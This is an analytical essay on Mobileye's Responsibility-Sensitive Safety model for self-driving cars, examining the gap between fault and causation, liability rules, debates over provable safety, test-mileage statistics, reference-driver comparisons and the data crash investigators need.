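A vehicle can be at fault in the model without having caused the crash. In the base example, if the leader hits a boulder and stops at once, and the ego vehicle then brakes at 0.45 g instead of the required 0.5 g, the ego vehicle has violated its proper response. But braking at 0.5 g would only have reduced the impact speed from 74 to 71 km/h. The opposite case, in which a vehicle isn't at fault but could have prevented the crash by driving differently, matters more for Mobileye's promise.

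### Blameless by definition

In the December 2017 version of their paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues formally define responsibility as a failure to make the proper response, and in the October 2018 version they express the same idea in a sentence of prose. A car that makes the proper response therefore can't be responsible, whatever that response is.

Proving that a car is never at fault under a model's own rules shows very little by itself. If a model's only rule were that a car must sound its horn before it hits anything, a car that always did so would never be at fault in that model, even when it caused a crash.

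RSS has more substance than the horn rule because it comes with a proof that two cars won't collide if both comply. So if they collide and one of them complied, the other must have broken a rule, and its violation is a cause of the crash. But the violation need not be the only cause, because the compliant car might also have avoided the crash by driving differently, and the proof doesn't cover that.

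Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also test their definitions against common sense. They reject the rule that a car hitting another from behind is always to blame, because the car in front might have rolled backwards down a hill. They also reject the rule that a driver facing a red light is always to blame. If a car is stuck in the junction after its light has turned red, a driver with a green light and enough room must stop for it. These corrections are sensible, but they concern whom people would blame and don't establish whether the other driver could also have prevented the crash.

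### The pedestrian at the red light

One of the paper's examples shows the difference between fault and cause. A pedestrian stands on the sidewalk at a crossing with a red light, and a car approaches with a green one. The car has priority, so it may assume the pedestrian will stay there. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has a safe distance, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out when the distance is no longer safe and the car hits them as a result, "the vehicle is not responsible". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the car can drive at a normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian".

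Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, and there is no room to swerve. The car responds after half a second and brakes at 0.8 g, the hardest braking that RSS permits with the base example's limits. It does everything the rules require, including the fifth, and still hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. At 42 km/h, with the same response time and brakes, it would have stopped half a metre short of the pedestrian. Driving the last 50 m before the crossing at 42 km/h would have taken about 0.7 seconds longer.

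The crash therefore had at least two causes: the pedestrian stepped out, and the car was travelling at 50 km/h. The car's speed was a cause even if, as many people would say, only the pedestrian was to blame.

A higher speed even makes the car blameless in more cases. The model clears the car if the pedestrian steps out so close that no permitted manoeuvre can avoid the collision, and that distance grows with speed. With the same response time and braking, and no room to swerve, it is:

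| Car's speed | Distance within which the car can't avoid the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m |
| 50 km/h | 19 m |
| 70 km/h | 34 m |

The RSS distance formulas contain no speed limit. Suppose a car is doing 70 km/h where the limit is 50 and hits a pedestrian who stepped out against a red light 30 m ahead. The car is not at fault under RSS, even though it could easily have stopped if it had been driving at the limit. Other software would presumably keep a real vehicle within the speed limit, but whether the vehicle is at fault under RSS wouldn't depend on that.

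The example also leaves out what the pedestrian was doing beforehand. A careful driver would slow down for two children pushing each other at the kerb, or for someone walking towards the road while looking at a phone. A regulator could set wider limits for such cases, as for hidden pedestrians, but in the paper's example the red light alone allows the car to keep its speed.

### The defence from reasonable care

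Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer that the duty of care requires only *reasonable* care, which can't mean preparing for the worst case. To stop for anyone who might step out 2 m ahead, a car would have to pass every waiting pedestrian at about 10 km/h, even with a green light.

The researchers also want the vehicle to do more than avoid blame in the narrow sense. It should be cautious enough to make up for other people's "reasonable mistakes". RSS is stricter in this respect than a driver who insists on the right of way.

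A vehicle can take as much care as anyone could fairly ask and still contribute to a crash. This is a good argument for accepting some crashes, but it doesn't show that the vehicle wasn't a cause.

Asking whether the crash would have happened if the vehicle had acted differently is too broad a test for blame, since any car could have avoided its crash by staying off the road. People have to compare what the vehicle did with a specific alternative, such as approaching the crossing at 42 km/h, and decide whether it should have done that. The promise that an RSS vehicle never causes a crash is false in the plain sense of "cause", as the red-light example shows. If "cause" means "cause through a lack of reasonable care", the promise is true only if the RSS rules and limits match reasonable care, which the mathematics can't prove.

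Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the norms of careful driving change over time and become clearer as courts decide cases. Regulators would therefore have to keep revising the limits. The norms for machines may also differ from those for people. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* mentions evidence that people hold self-driving vehicles to a higher standard than human drivers. If so, a verdict of "not responsible" could match common sense about a human driver but not about an automated one.

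### When several parties contribute

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a crash modelled on a real one. A robotaxi is turning left at night across the path of an oncoming car. The oncoming car is speeding, but it is in a turn-only lane, so the robotaxi's software predicts that it will slow down and turn. Instead, the car continues straight without slowing. The robotaxi detects that its plan has failed and makes an emergency stop in the other car's lane. The two collide, injuring several people. The company argues that the crash shouldn't count against its safety record because the other driver was more at fault.

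Koopman and Widen think a similar crash would probably have happened with the same timing even if the other driver had kept to the speed limit. Traffic was probably light at that hour, so the robotaxi could have waited for the car to pass. Stopping in its lane may have made things worse.

RSS would have been stricter than the robotaxi on one point, because a car that must allow for every possible route can't rely on a lane marking. But, as in Mobileye's own junction example, the robotaxi could still bear no blame under RSS if the speeding driver had enough room to stop and failed to brake, even though the robotaxi could have prevented the crash by waiting a few seconds.

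Official investigators also find several causes for one crash. In the Tempe case, the NTSB named the Uber car's operator as the probable cause and listed Uber, the state of Arizona and the pedestrian as contributing factors. Marc Green, writing on the website Visual Expert, objects that investigators are too quick to blame the person closest to the accident. The car had completed the test route 72 times without incident, which he argues made a loss of vigilance inevitable. RSS can't settle this dispute, because it compares the movements of two road users and doesn't consider the operator's phone, the company's staffing or the state's supervision.

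A vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching another vehicle. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that entered a freeway, tried to drive around a Waymo car and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 m) onto the road below. RSS defines responsibility only for the cars that collide, so it can't be used to judge the Waymo car. Whether the Waymo car did anything wrong depends on why the SUV's driver wanted to get around it.

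### How courts divide fault

In most crash cases, an injured person sues for negligence. They must show that the other party owed them a duty of care, failed to take that care, and so caused them harm. RSS is a proposed definition of taking care. Even if it matched the law perfectly, it would settle only whether the driver was careful enough, not whether the driver caused the crash.

Courts can also divide fault, under rules that vary from state to state in the US. Koopman and Widen describe three. Under pure comparative fault, the injured person's compensation shrinks in proportion to their own share of the fault. Under the modified version, they get nothing if their share is 50 percent or more. Under contributory negligence, they get nothing if they were at fault at all. If the pedestrian in the red-light example suffered $100,000 of harm, they would receive:

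| Rule | Pedestrian 40% at fault | Pedestrian 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Modified comparative fault | $60,000 | Nothing |
| Contributory negligence | Nothing | Nothing |

The pedestrian's legal position depends heavily on state law, although the causes of the crash are the same in every state. Under RSS, both parties can be responsible, but the model doesn't specify how much of the responsibility each one bears.

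Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) do treat responsibility as a matter of degree. In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, they use recorded traffic to estimate each road user's share of responsibility, based on how much that person changes their intended behaviour to keep everyone safe. If two cars merge and one slows down much more than the other, its driver has taken on more of the responsibility. These estimates can show who usually gives way, but not who should have given way, so they can't replace a judgement of fault either.

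An injured person may also sue the manufacturer under product liability, arguing that the vehicle was defective. The defect may be a faulty part, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. Proof that the car followed RSS would be an incomplete defence, because the claimant could argue that the RSS limits were themselves the defect. US courts often consider whether a feasible safer design would have prevented the harm. In the red-light example, software that slowed the car by 8 km/h near waiting pedestrians might be such a design.

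A jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible for a crash even when the driver made the more obvious mistake. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025 that a driver was 67 percent responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and Tesla 33 percent. The driver had been looking for a dropped phone while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The case didn't involve RSS or a driverless car.

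Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that the woman injured in the Cruise crash in San Francisco received a settlement of roughly $10 million, although a human driver had hit her first. A settlement isn't a finding of fault, but this one shows that a company can pay heavily, without any verdict, for a crash that someone else started.

*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of the field, reports that countries have been slow to pass specific rules on who is liable for an automated vehicle. It mentions Germany's division of liability among manufacturer, owner and driver as a possible model. It also describes the argument that automated vehicles may become too expensive for most people if the law holds them to a much higher standard than human drivers. One proposal would therefore limit manufacturers' liability if they take reasonable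 steps to control the risks.

In the US, *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) finds that state laws differ and that federal policy documents have no legal force and don't clearly address liability. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by requiring the government to publish safety principles under which automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". According to a consultation response from RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, officials will use the principles to approve vehicles, monitor them on the road and assess their performance each year. Because the standard compares vehicles with human drivers and doesn't specify safe distances, a manufacturer would still have to argue that RSS satisfies it.

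### The reasonable-driver standard

Koopman and Widen propose a similar standard for lawsuits. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) suggests that the law recognise a "computer driver", a legal fiction that lets a court judge the software's driving as it would judge a person's. If the computer driver were negligent, the manufacturer would be responsible. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) stresses that the benchmark is a "reasonable driver", not an "average driver". The average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

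Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that product liability should be a last resort when a driverless car runs a red light and kills someone on a crossing. A human driver who did this would usually be negligent simply for breaking the traffic law. If product liability were the only option, the victim's family might have to prove a defect in millions of lines of software.

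The standard applies to each crash separately, so a good overall record does not excuse a particular crash. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They also want to prevent companies from shifting blame onto the people in the car. In their example, police arrest a passenger who was asleep in a seat that the manufacturer had provided for sleeping. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman propose rules for when responsibility passes between computer and human. They warn that without clear rules on contributory negligence, the complexity of these handovers could shield manufacturers from liability.

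RSS and the reasonable-driver standard both start from the duty of care, but they differ in what they require:

| | RSS | Reasonable driver |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Formulas with limits set in advance | A judgement about the particular crash |
| Speed before the danger appears | Whatever the assumed limits allow | Must suit the visible risks |
| Other people's rule-breaking | The vehicle must avoid the crash if a permitted manoeuvre exists | The driver must also anticipate common violations |
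| Can engineers check it before the crash? | Yes, given correct data | Only roughly |

Koopman and Widen expect a computer driver to allow for speeding, rolling stops, cars that enter a junction just after their light turns red, and pedestrians who cross away from a crossing. These are illegal or careless, but every experienced driver has seen them. RSS responds once they create a dangerous situation, whereas a reasonable driver may slow down before that.

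RSS is more predictable than a standard of reasonable care. An engineer can't program a car to "be reasonable", and two juries may disagree about the same crash. A jury also knows how the crash ended, which can make a risk seem more obvious than it was at the time. And a human benchmark may be too low for a machine that reacts faster than a person and watches in all directions.

It therefore makes sense to use both, for different purposes. Engineers and regulators can use RSS as a minimum standard that they check in advance, and a court can treat a breach as evidence of carelessness. But compliance shouldn't settle the case, because the minimum standard leaves out precautions that a careful person would take. In the red-light example, a jury could accept that the car kept every RSS distance and still find that it should have slowed down for two children pushing each other at the kerb.

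### Who gets to assign the blame

Some robotaxi supporters want to count only the crashes for which the robotaxi was at fault. Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* objects that this gives companies less reason to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes. It also notes that drivers who run into a car that brakes for no reason usually take the blame.

Blame is also slow to determine and easy to distort. A court may take years to reach a verdict, and a settlement usually leaves the question open. In the meantime, the company has most of the data and a strong interest in the answer. Koopman describes a company whose robotaxis hit the same towed vehicle twice on one trip. The company blamed the tow truck for positioning the vehicle "improperly", but later issued a recall to fix its own software.

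Waymo said the child in the Santa Monica crash had entered the road "suddenly", and Zoox used the same word about the car door that its robotaxi hit. In the earlier essay on "unavoidable" crashes, Koopman argues that the word suggests the victim was to blame, and asks how else a pedestrian could appear from behind an SUV.

RSS could help with part of this problem. Koopman wants an objective method for assigning blame, with independent review, and anyone with the data can repeat the RSS calculation. That would be better than a company's own account of the crash. But an outside reviewer would need the raw sensor data, and someone other than the manufacturer would have to choose the limits used in the calculation. The result would still only determine fault as the model defines it. It would not divide blame among the parties or identify what else could have prevented the crash.

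### The LessWrong exchange

In September 2024, David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, posted an essay on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, that used RSS as a test case in a wider debate about whether anyone can prove an AI system safe. Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, answers critics who think formal proof is useless for systems in the physical world. He proposes a car with three kinds of guarantee: verified basic software, sensors with known failure rates, and a simple, provable layer that uses RSS to block unsafe actions by the neural network that drives.

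The original text claimed that if other cars follow the law, or all cars follow the rules, RSS cars "will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called this "a total misrepresentation". The proof doesn't rule out crashes where the system overestimates its braking on a slippery road, where the software misreads the road layout even though the sensors work, or where an obstacle forces the car off the marked road.

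Habryka was right about this sentence. Manheim replied that the essay was about *causing* accidents, then conceded that "have" should have been "cause" and corrected it. Manheim also made exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts and events such as lightning strikes.

Habryka's claim that RSS doesn't mention pedestrians was wrong. Manheim pointed to the paper, and another commenter found that Mobileye's description of the fourth rule mentioned children near a school. Habryka then argued that the paper treats pedestrians only briefly and assumes that they follow RSS too. His description is accurate for the claim that no collisions happen at all, but less so for the car's own duties, because on a residential street the car must allow for a standing pedestrian to move in any direction, though only by 50 cm.

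They also disagreed about slippery roads. Manheim assigned these to ordinary safety engineering, which already deals with brakes and weather. That division is reasonable, but it makes the problem sound more settled than it is, because unexpected ice can still make an otherwise safe gap far too short.

The dispute over the word "causing" matters most for RSS. Habryka called the word confusing and doubted that RSS proves a car can't cause an accident. A car might comply with RSS and still drive recklessly near pedestrians because its assumptions about them were wrong. Manheim answered that safety among many people means each person follows rules that minimise foreseeable dangers. If a safe system had to prevent all harm, only a "universal dictator" could be safe.

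Habryka's point holds without requiring cars to prevent all harm, which Manheim rightly calls an impossible standard. The car in the red-light example could have prevented the crash by giving up less than a second, so even Manheim's corrected sentence is too strong, and "will only be at fault in the model" would be more accurate. Manheim also wrote that the fifth rule isn't generally needed for the guarantee of not being at fault. The no-collision proof doesn't need it, because it uses only the basic responses, but a car that fails to make an available evasive manoeuvre has broken the fifth rule and is at fault.

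Another commenter argued that nobody can say exactly who caused a crash. If a car slides on ice, the city might have prevented it by salting the road. If someone removes a stop sign, that person is clearly to blame for a resulting crash, but a good driver might still have recognised that the junction was risky. The commenter concluded that a formal model can sort behaviour into reasonable and unreasonable, but may never cover enough unusual cases to justify the term "provably safe". This objection is strong against using RSS as a general test of causation, but weaker against using it in common situations such as following another car.

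Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, pointed out that a car can act cautiously under uncertainty only if its perception system measures that uncertainty correctly. He considers this solved for situations like those in the training data, but thinks no one can guarantee that a system will recognise something truly new. The same applies to predicting how toddlers, kangaroos or people on new kinds of scooter will move. He concluded that safety "in an open world cannot be proved".

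Manheim agreed with that as a general statement but denied that it affects the narrower task of designing cars that don't cause accidents. This reply is weak because a car that fails to recognise an unfamiliar object and hits it has caused an accident in any ordinary sense of the word. Manheim's design allows for sensor failures at a known rate, but engineers can't measure the failure rate for kinds of objects they have never encountered.

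Dietterich suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means roughly "given", and proposed measuring progress by how much researchers can shrink the list of assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and added the words to the title. Better sensors and brakes can shrink some of the assumptions behind RSS. But better engineering can't establish that the assumed limits amount to reasonable care, because that depends on what people may fairly expect of one another on the road.

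## What tests and crash records can show

One well-documented crash caused by an RSS vehicle could refute the claim that these vehicles never cause crashes. A clean record can't confirm the claim as easily, because the vehicles may not have driven far enough to cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this difficulty to argue for a proof instead of test driving.

### How many miles a clean record needs

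"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" uses a short lemma to show the limits of test driving. Suppose a vehicle has a fatal crash with probability p in each hour of driving, independently of every other hour. The chance of no fatal crash in m hours is (1 − p)^m. For small p, 1 − p is at least e^(−2p), so the chance of no fatal crash in 1/p hours is at least e⁻², or 13.5%. The actual chance is about 37%. A vehicle that averages one fatal crash per million hours therefore has a better than one-in-three chance of driving its first million hours without one. A test of that length can't reliably distinguish it from a vehicle that never crashes.

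Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that an automated vehicle would need to drive more than a million hours, or 30 million miles at an average of 30 mph, to show that it matches human drivers. The same calculation gives their figure of 30 billion miles for a vehicle a thousand times better. Meeting the usual standard of 95% confidence takes longer, because a vehicle with a fatal-crash rate of p per hour must have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This requires ln 20 / p hours, or about 3/p, without a fatal crash. If one fatal crash occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p hours.

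| Claim | 1/p hours | 95% confidence, no fatal crash | 95% confidence, one fatal crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one fatal crash per million hours | 30 million miles | 90 million miles | 142 million miles |
| At most one per billion hours | 30 billion miles | 90 billion miles | 142 billion miles |

The human benchmark is uncertain too. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) cites a rate of one fatal crash per 3.4 million hours, which would raise the 90 million miles to about 306 million.

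Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also doubt the shortcuts for testing safety. A company can collect easy miles on empty roads. Counts of disengagements, the moments when a safety driver has to take over, may not predict the rare, difficult crashes. If a company tests a fixed list of scenarios, its engineers may tune the vehicle to pass them.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" includes an objection to relying on simulation. Suppose a simulator predicts the crash rate of one driving policy almost perfectly. Engineers then change the policy, and once in a hundred million hours the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not reproduce that confusion, because the old policy never provoked it. This is a strong objection to using a simulator to prove a very low crash rate, and it applies equally to simulations in which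 RSS performs well.

### What a proof leaves to measurement

Because the RSS result about the car ahead is proved mathematically, engineers can change the planner without repeating billions of miles of driving to re-establish it, provided the RSS layer is separate from the planner and works correctly. They still have to show that the software implements the formulas and that the premises hold on real roads.

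Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish *functional safety*, which concerns faults in hardware and software, from *nominal safety*, which concerns whether the vehicle makes safe decisions when everything works. RSS addresses nominal safety. A failed brake controller or a bug in the RSS layer falls under functional safety, which has its own standard, ISO 26262, and requires separate evidence.

Premises can take less data to test than crash rates because premises fail more often than crashes happen. Suppose a developer wants to show that lead vehicles brake harder than B, the assumed limit, at most once in 10,000 hours of following. About 30,000 hours without such an event would be enough for 95% confidence. Engineers could use recordings of ordinary traffic, since how hard a driver brakes depends little on the software in the car behind.

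Knowing how often lead vehicles brake harder than B isn't enough to establish the rate of fatal crashes. If they do so once in 10,000 hours, keeping fatal crashes from this cause below one in a billion hours requires that fewer than one in 100,000 of these events end in a death. The no-collision proof can't be used to estimate that share, because it covers only lead vehicles that stay within B. Developers would need data on how hard lead vehicles brake, how large the gaps are at the time, and how much better than the minimum their own vehicles respond.

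### RSS against other reference drivers

Regulators have compared RSS with other models for a more modest purpose. United Nations Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, was the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems. It originally covered motorway driving at up to 60 km/h. It requires vehicles to avoid collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) points out that this standard implies some risk will remain.

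To decide what is preventable, regulators simulate a *reference driver*. If the reference driver avoids the crash, an approved vehicle must avoid it too. Mattas and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared four candidates:

- **Reg157**, a formula in the regulation, brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds if a car cuts in too close.
- **The careful human driver**, also in the regulation, takes 0.75 seconds to react and then builds up to 7.6 m/s², but only if a collision is less than two seconds away.
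- **RSS** takes 0.75 seconds to respond to a dangerous situation, then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s².
- **The Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM)**, the researchers' own proposal, brakes gently at the first sign of risk and harder as the danger grows, up to 6 m/s².

Under the Reg157 formula, a crash is preventable if the time to collision exceeds the closing speed divided by 12 m/s², plus 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this means a gap of at least 11.8 m. A crash with a car that cuts in 12 m ahead therefore counts as preventable, but a crash with one that cuts in 10 m ahead does not.

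The researchers replayed 99 severe cut-ins from drone recordings of German motorways, choosing cases in which the time to collision fell to five seconds or less. The real drivers avoided a crash in all 99. To check for overcaution, the researchers also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of cars that stayed in neighbouring lanes, where braking for the other car was unnecessary.

| Reference driver | Crashes in 99 cut-ins | Needless braking in 243,897 pairs |
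|---|---|---|
| Reg157 | 14 | 0 |
| Careful human driver | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| FSM | 0 | 15,782 |

RSS avoided every crash here and braked needlessly in only 0.3% of the pairs, compared with 6.5% for FSM. But it braked hard, in one case slowing the car by 25 m/s (90 km/h). Mattas and colleagues think such hard braking could surprise other drivers and disrupt traffic.

The 99 cut-ins can't show that RSS is safer than people, because they include only cases that people handled successfully. In the cases where Reg157 and the careful-driver model failed, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s², apparently because they saw the cut-in coming. Even if the cut-ins were a random sample of severe ones, 99 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

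In RSS, the basic proper response to a cut-in is only for the RSS car to stop its own sideways movement. Mattas and colleagues' simulated RSS driver also brakes whenever that doesn't make the situation safe, so part of its perfect score is due to their interpretation of RSS.

That extra braking also caused crashes in some of the cut-ins Mattas and colleagues simulated, where the gap was small, the other car drifted slowly and the difference in speed was large. None of the other three models crashed in these cases, and a vehicle that kept its speed and course would have passed safely. For example, suppose the ego vehicle is passing a car that is 14 m/s slower and will drift into its path in 1.5 seconds. The ego vehicle must gain 20 m to get completely clear. At a steady speed, it gains 21 m in that time. If it brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.75 seconds, it gains only 19.3 m, and the cars touch.

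In tests where the car ahead braked suddenly, the RSS driver crashed in a few very fast cases when the leader braked much harder than the assumed 6 m/s². Mattas and colleagues say a more cautious value would have prevented those crashes. The careful human driver and FSM avoided every crash, but the three drivers started at different following distances. At 130 km/h with the published settings, the RSS driver follows about 69 m behind, the careful human driver 72 m and FSM about 155 m. FSM's extra distance probably explains much of its advantage.

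When the car ahead swerved away to reveal a stationary car, all three models avoided every crash at 60 km/h but failed in some cases at motorway speeds. Anticipation couldn't help because the models had no information about the stationary car until the car ahead moved.

The comparison isn't entirely neutral, since its authors designed FSM and successfully proposed it for an amendment to the regulation. They also didn't calibrate the settings, and they warn that different values would change the results. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses the same four reference drivers to show that changing which set of numbers describes a scenario has different effects depending on the driver being tested. A pass rate therefore depends on how testers set up their scenarios.

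### Blame in generated crashes

Reference drivers can also help decide who is responsible for a crash. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) ask whether another driver would have avoided the crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) instead applied the RSS definition of responsibility to simulated crashes.

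In one study, researchers trained software to control a nearby car so that it provoked collisions with an automated vehicle. They then replayed each collision with the nearby car moving exactly as before, but let a reference driver control the automated vehicle's speed. If the reference driver avoided the collision, they attributed the original collision to the automated vehicle. The reference drivers were FSM, RSS, and CC-JP, a Japanese model of a careful driver.

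The main test produced 408 crashes in scenes based on city driving in Boston and Singapore. The automated vehicle was at fault in 79.7% of them under CC-JP, 88.7% under FSM and 97.1% under RSS. It was at fault under all three models in 73.8% of the crashes and under none in 2.2%. In the remaining 24%, or about 98 crashes, fault depended on the model used.

The models don't keep the same order everywhere:

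| Source of the crashes | FSM | CC-JP | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| Chinese motorways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| German roundabout | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |
| City driving, with a simpler rule-based attacker | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |

Of the methods compared, RSS assigns fault to the automated vehicle most often in the first three rows and least often in the last. The rule-based attacker in the last row exceeded limits on realistic movement in 73% of its time steps, so that row is weak evidence about ordinary traffic, but it does show that RSS isn't always the strictest method.

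A high percentage for RSS means a simulated RSS driver would have avoided most of these crashes. It doesn't show that RSS vehicles would avoid 97% of crashes on the road, because the attacker had learned to defeat a different planner. An attacker trained against an RSS vehicle would learn to exploit that vehicle's weaknesses. The replay also leaves out any reaction by the other driver to the change in speed.

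These verdicts also do not match fault in the RSS model, which depends on whether the vehicle failed to follow its proper response. The replay comes closer to testing causation because it compares what the vehicle did with a specific alternative.

If any reference driver avoids a crash, braking could have prevented it, given the other car's movements. If they all fail, a better driver might still have escaped, perhaps by steering, which the reference drivers can't do. Xiao and colleagues therefore describe the 88.7% of crashes that FSM avoided as a lower bound on the share that were preventable. Combining the reference drivers' results raises that bound to 97.8%, the share of crashes that at least one of them avoided.

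The researchers consider the method most reliable for conflicts along the direction of travel. It covers only one attacker at a time and only vehicles, so it can't yet be used to assess a crash with a pedestrian or cyclist.

### Vehicles that use Mobileye's system

MOIA is testing Mobileye's Drive in Volkswagen's electric ID. Buzz AD vans. Its fleet is the most relevant one on public roads, but it is still small. According to Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet*, MOIA had ten vans in the Hamburg trial on 3 December 2026, all with safety drivers, and more than 1,000 residents could book rides.

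MOIA began testing in Los Angeles in April 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). Volkswagen Group's *MOIA America to deploy autonomous ID. Buzz vehicles on the Uber platform* describes plans for more than 100 vans there, again with human operators on board. Series production starts only in 2027, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026).

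The clearest public crash reports are older. Platform Aeronaut, a website that republishes federal crash data, has five for ID. Buzz test vehicles in Austin, Texas, between January and June 2024. In each case, the automated system was engaged and nobody reported an injury:

- **January:** A van was waiting at a traffic light when the car behind moved forward into its bumper, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 1420-7081*.
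- **February:** A pickup driver honked and then hit a van waiting at a light, in *Report 1420-7244*.
- **April:** A car hit a van from behind in a turning lane, in *Report 1420-7671*.
- **May:** A van in a parking garage moved right and stopped for an oncoming car, whose mirror then scraped its lidar, in *Report 1420-7914*.
- **June:** An SUV hit a van from behind as it moved off with the queue at 9 mph (14 km/h), in *Report 1420-7995*.

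These accounts fit the claim that the automated vehicle wasn't at fault, but they barely test it. Four of the vans were standing still, and none of the crashes involved a high-speed cut-in, a hidden pedestrian or a slippery road. The reports also don't establish which software version the vans ran or which RSS limits it used.

No 2025 or 2026 crash report for the ID. Buzz AD seems to have attracted public attention. None appears among the 50 newest entries in Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, which date from June and July 2026. This may reflect good driving, little driving or alert safety drivers. Volkswagen and Mobileye don't seem to have published the fleet's mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. The record is too limited to support or refute the claim that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety vehicles never cause crashes.

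More driving will help, but slowly. If each van covered 50,000 miles a year, ten vans would take 180 years to reach the 90 million miles in the table, and 100 vans would take 18 years. Fleet operators can measure rates of minor crashes much sooner, but those rates are weaker evidence about deaths.

### Involvement, severity and fault

Waymo has a much longer record, but its cars aren't known to use RSS, so that record isn't evidence about RSS. It does show how the choice of measure affects a safety claim.

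The broadest measure is involvement, which counts every crash a vehicle is in, whoever caused it. Walford (2026) reports in *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* that an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study found Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. This measure requires no judgement of blame, and a company's results improve when its cars avoid crashes that other people's mistakes would have caused.

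A fleet with 68% fewer crashes than human drivers would still kill as many people per mile if its crashes were about three times as likely to be fatal. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that the institute considers the data promising but narrow. The insurers' association NAMIC wants figures on severity, causation and repair costs, as well as frequency, before its members change how they price automated miles.

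Of the 50 newest crash entries at Platform Aeronaut, 33 involve Waymo cars with the automated system engaged, and in 16 of those the car was stationary. Counting only crashes that were the automated vehicle's fault would probably exclude most of the 16. But a stationary car isn't always blameless, because it may have just braked for an object that wasn't there or stopped in a dangerous place.

Researchers at the US regulator NHTSA have tried to learn more from such reports. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) sorts 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025 by what the vehicles were doing beforehand. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) also records who had the right of way, using the written accounts and the location of the damage. Espeland stresses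 that the statistics are descriptive and makes no safety claims. NHTSA warns that several reports may describe the same crash.

### What a crash record must contain

Knowing who had the right of way and which bumper was damaged isn't enough to tell whether a vehicle broke an RSS rule or followed the rules when one of their assumptions was false, because either can lead to the same crash.

In the base example, with both cars at 25 m/s and 44.5 m apart, the ego vehicle hits the stationary leader at about 32 km/h if the leader brakes at 1.0 g instead of 0.8 g and the ego vehicle makes only its weakest permitted response. It hits the leader at the same speed if the leader brakes normally but the ego vehicle's brakes deliver 0.44 g instead of 0.5 g. The same crash happens if the sensors measure a gap of 44.5 m when it is really 36.5 m. Investigators might not be able to tell these crashes apart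 from the wreckage, even though the first comes from another driver braking harder than the assumed limit, the second from weak brakes and the third from a perception error.

To find out which it was, they need four kinds of data:

- **Sensor data:** the raw camera, radar and lidar recordings, from which they can reconstruct the actual road
- **The represented scene:** the objects, positions, speeds, lanes and priorities that the software passed to RSS
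- **The limits in force:** the values of ρ, a, b, B and the sideways limits at that moment
- **The response:** what RSS required, what the software commanded and what the brakes and steering delivered

All four need the same clock, because an error of half a second can turn a correct response into a late one. With them, investigators can make these comparisons:

| Compare | A mismatch points to |
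|---|---|
| The actual road with the represented scene | A perception error |
| Other road users' movements with the limits in force | A driver or pedestrian outside the assumed limits |
| The required response with the commanded one | A broken rule |
| The commanded response with the delivered one | Weak brakes, poor grip or a mechanical fault |

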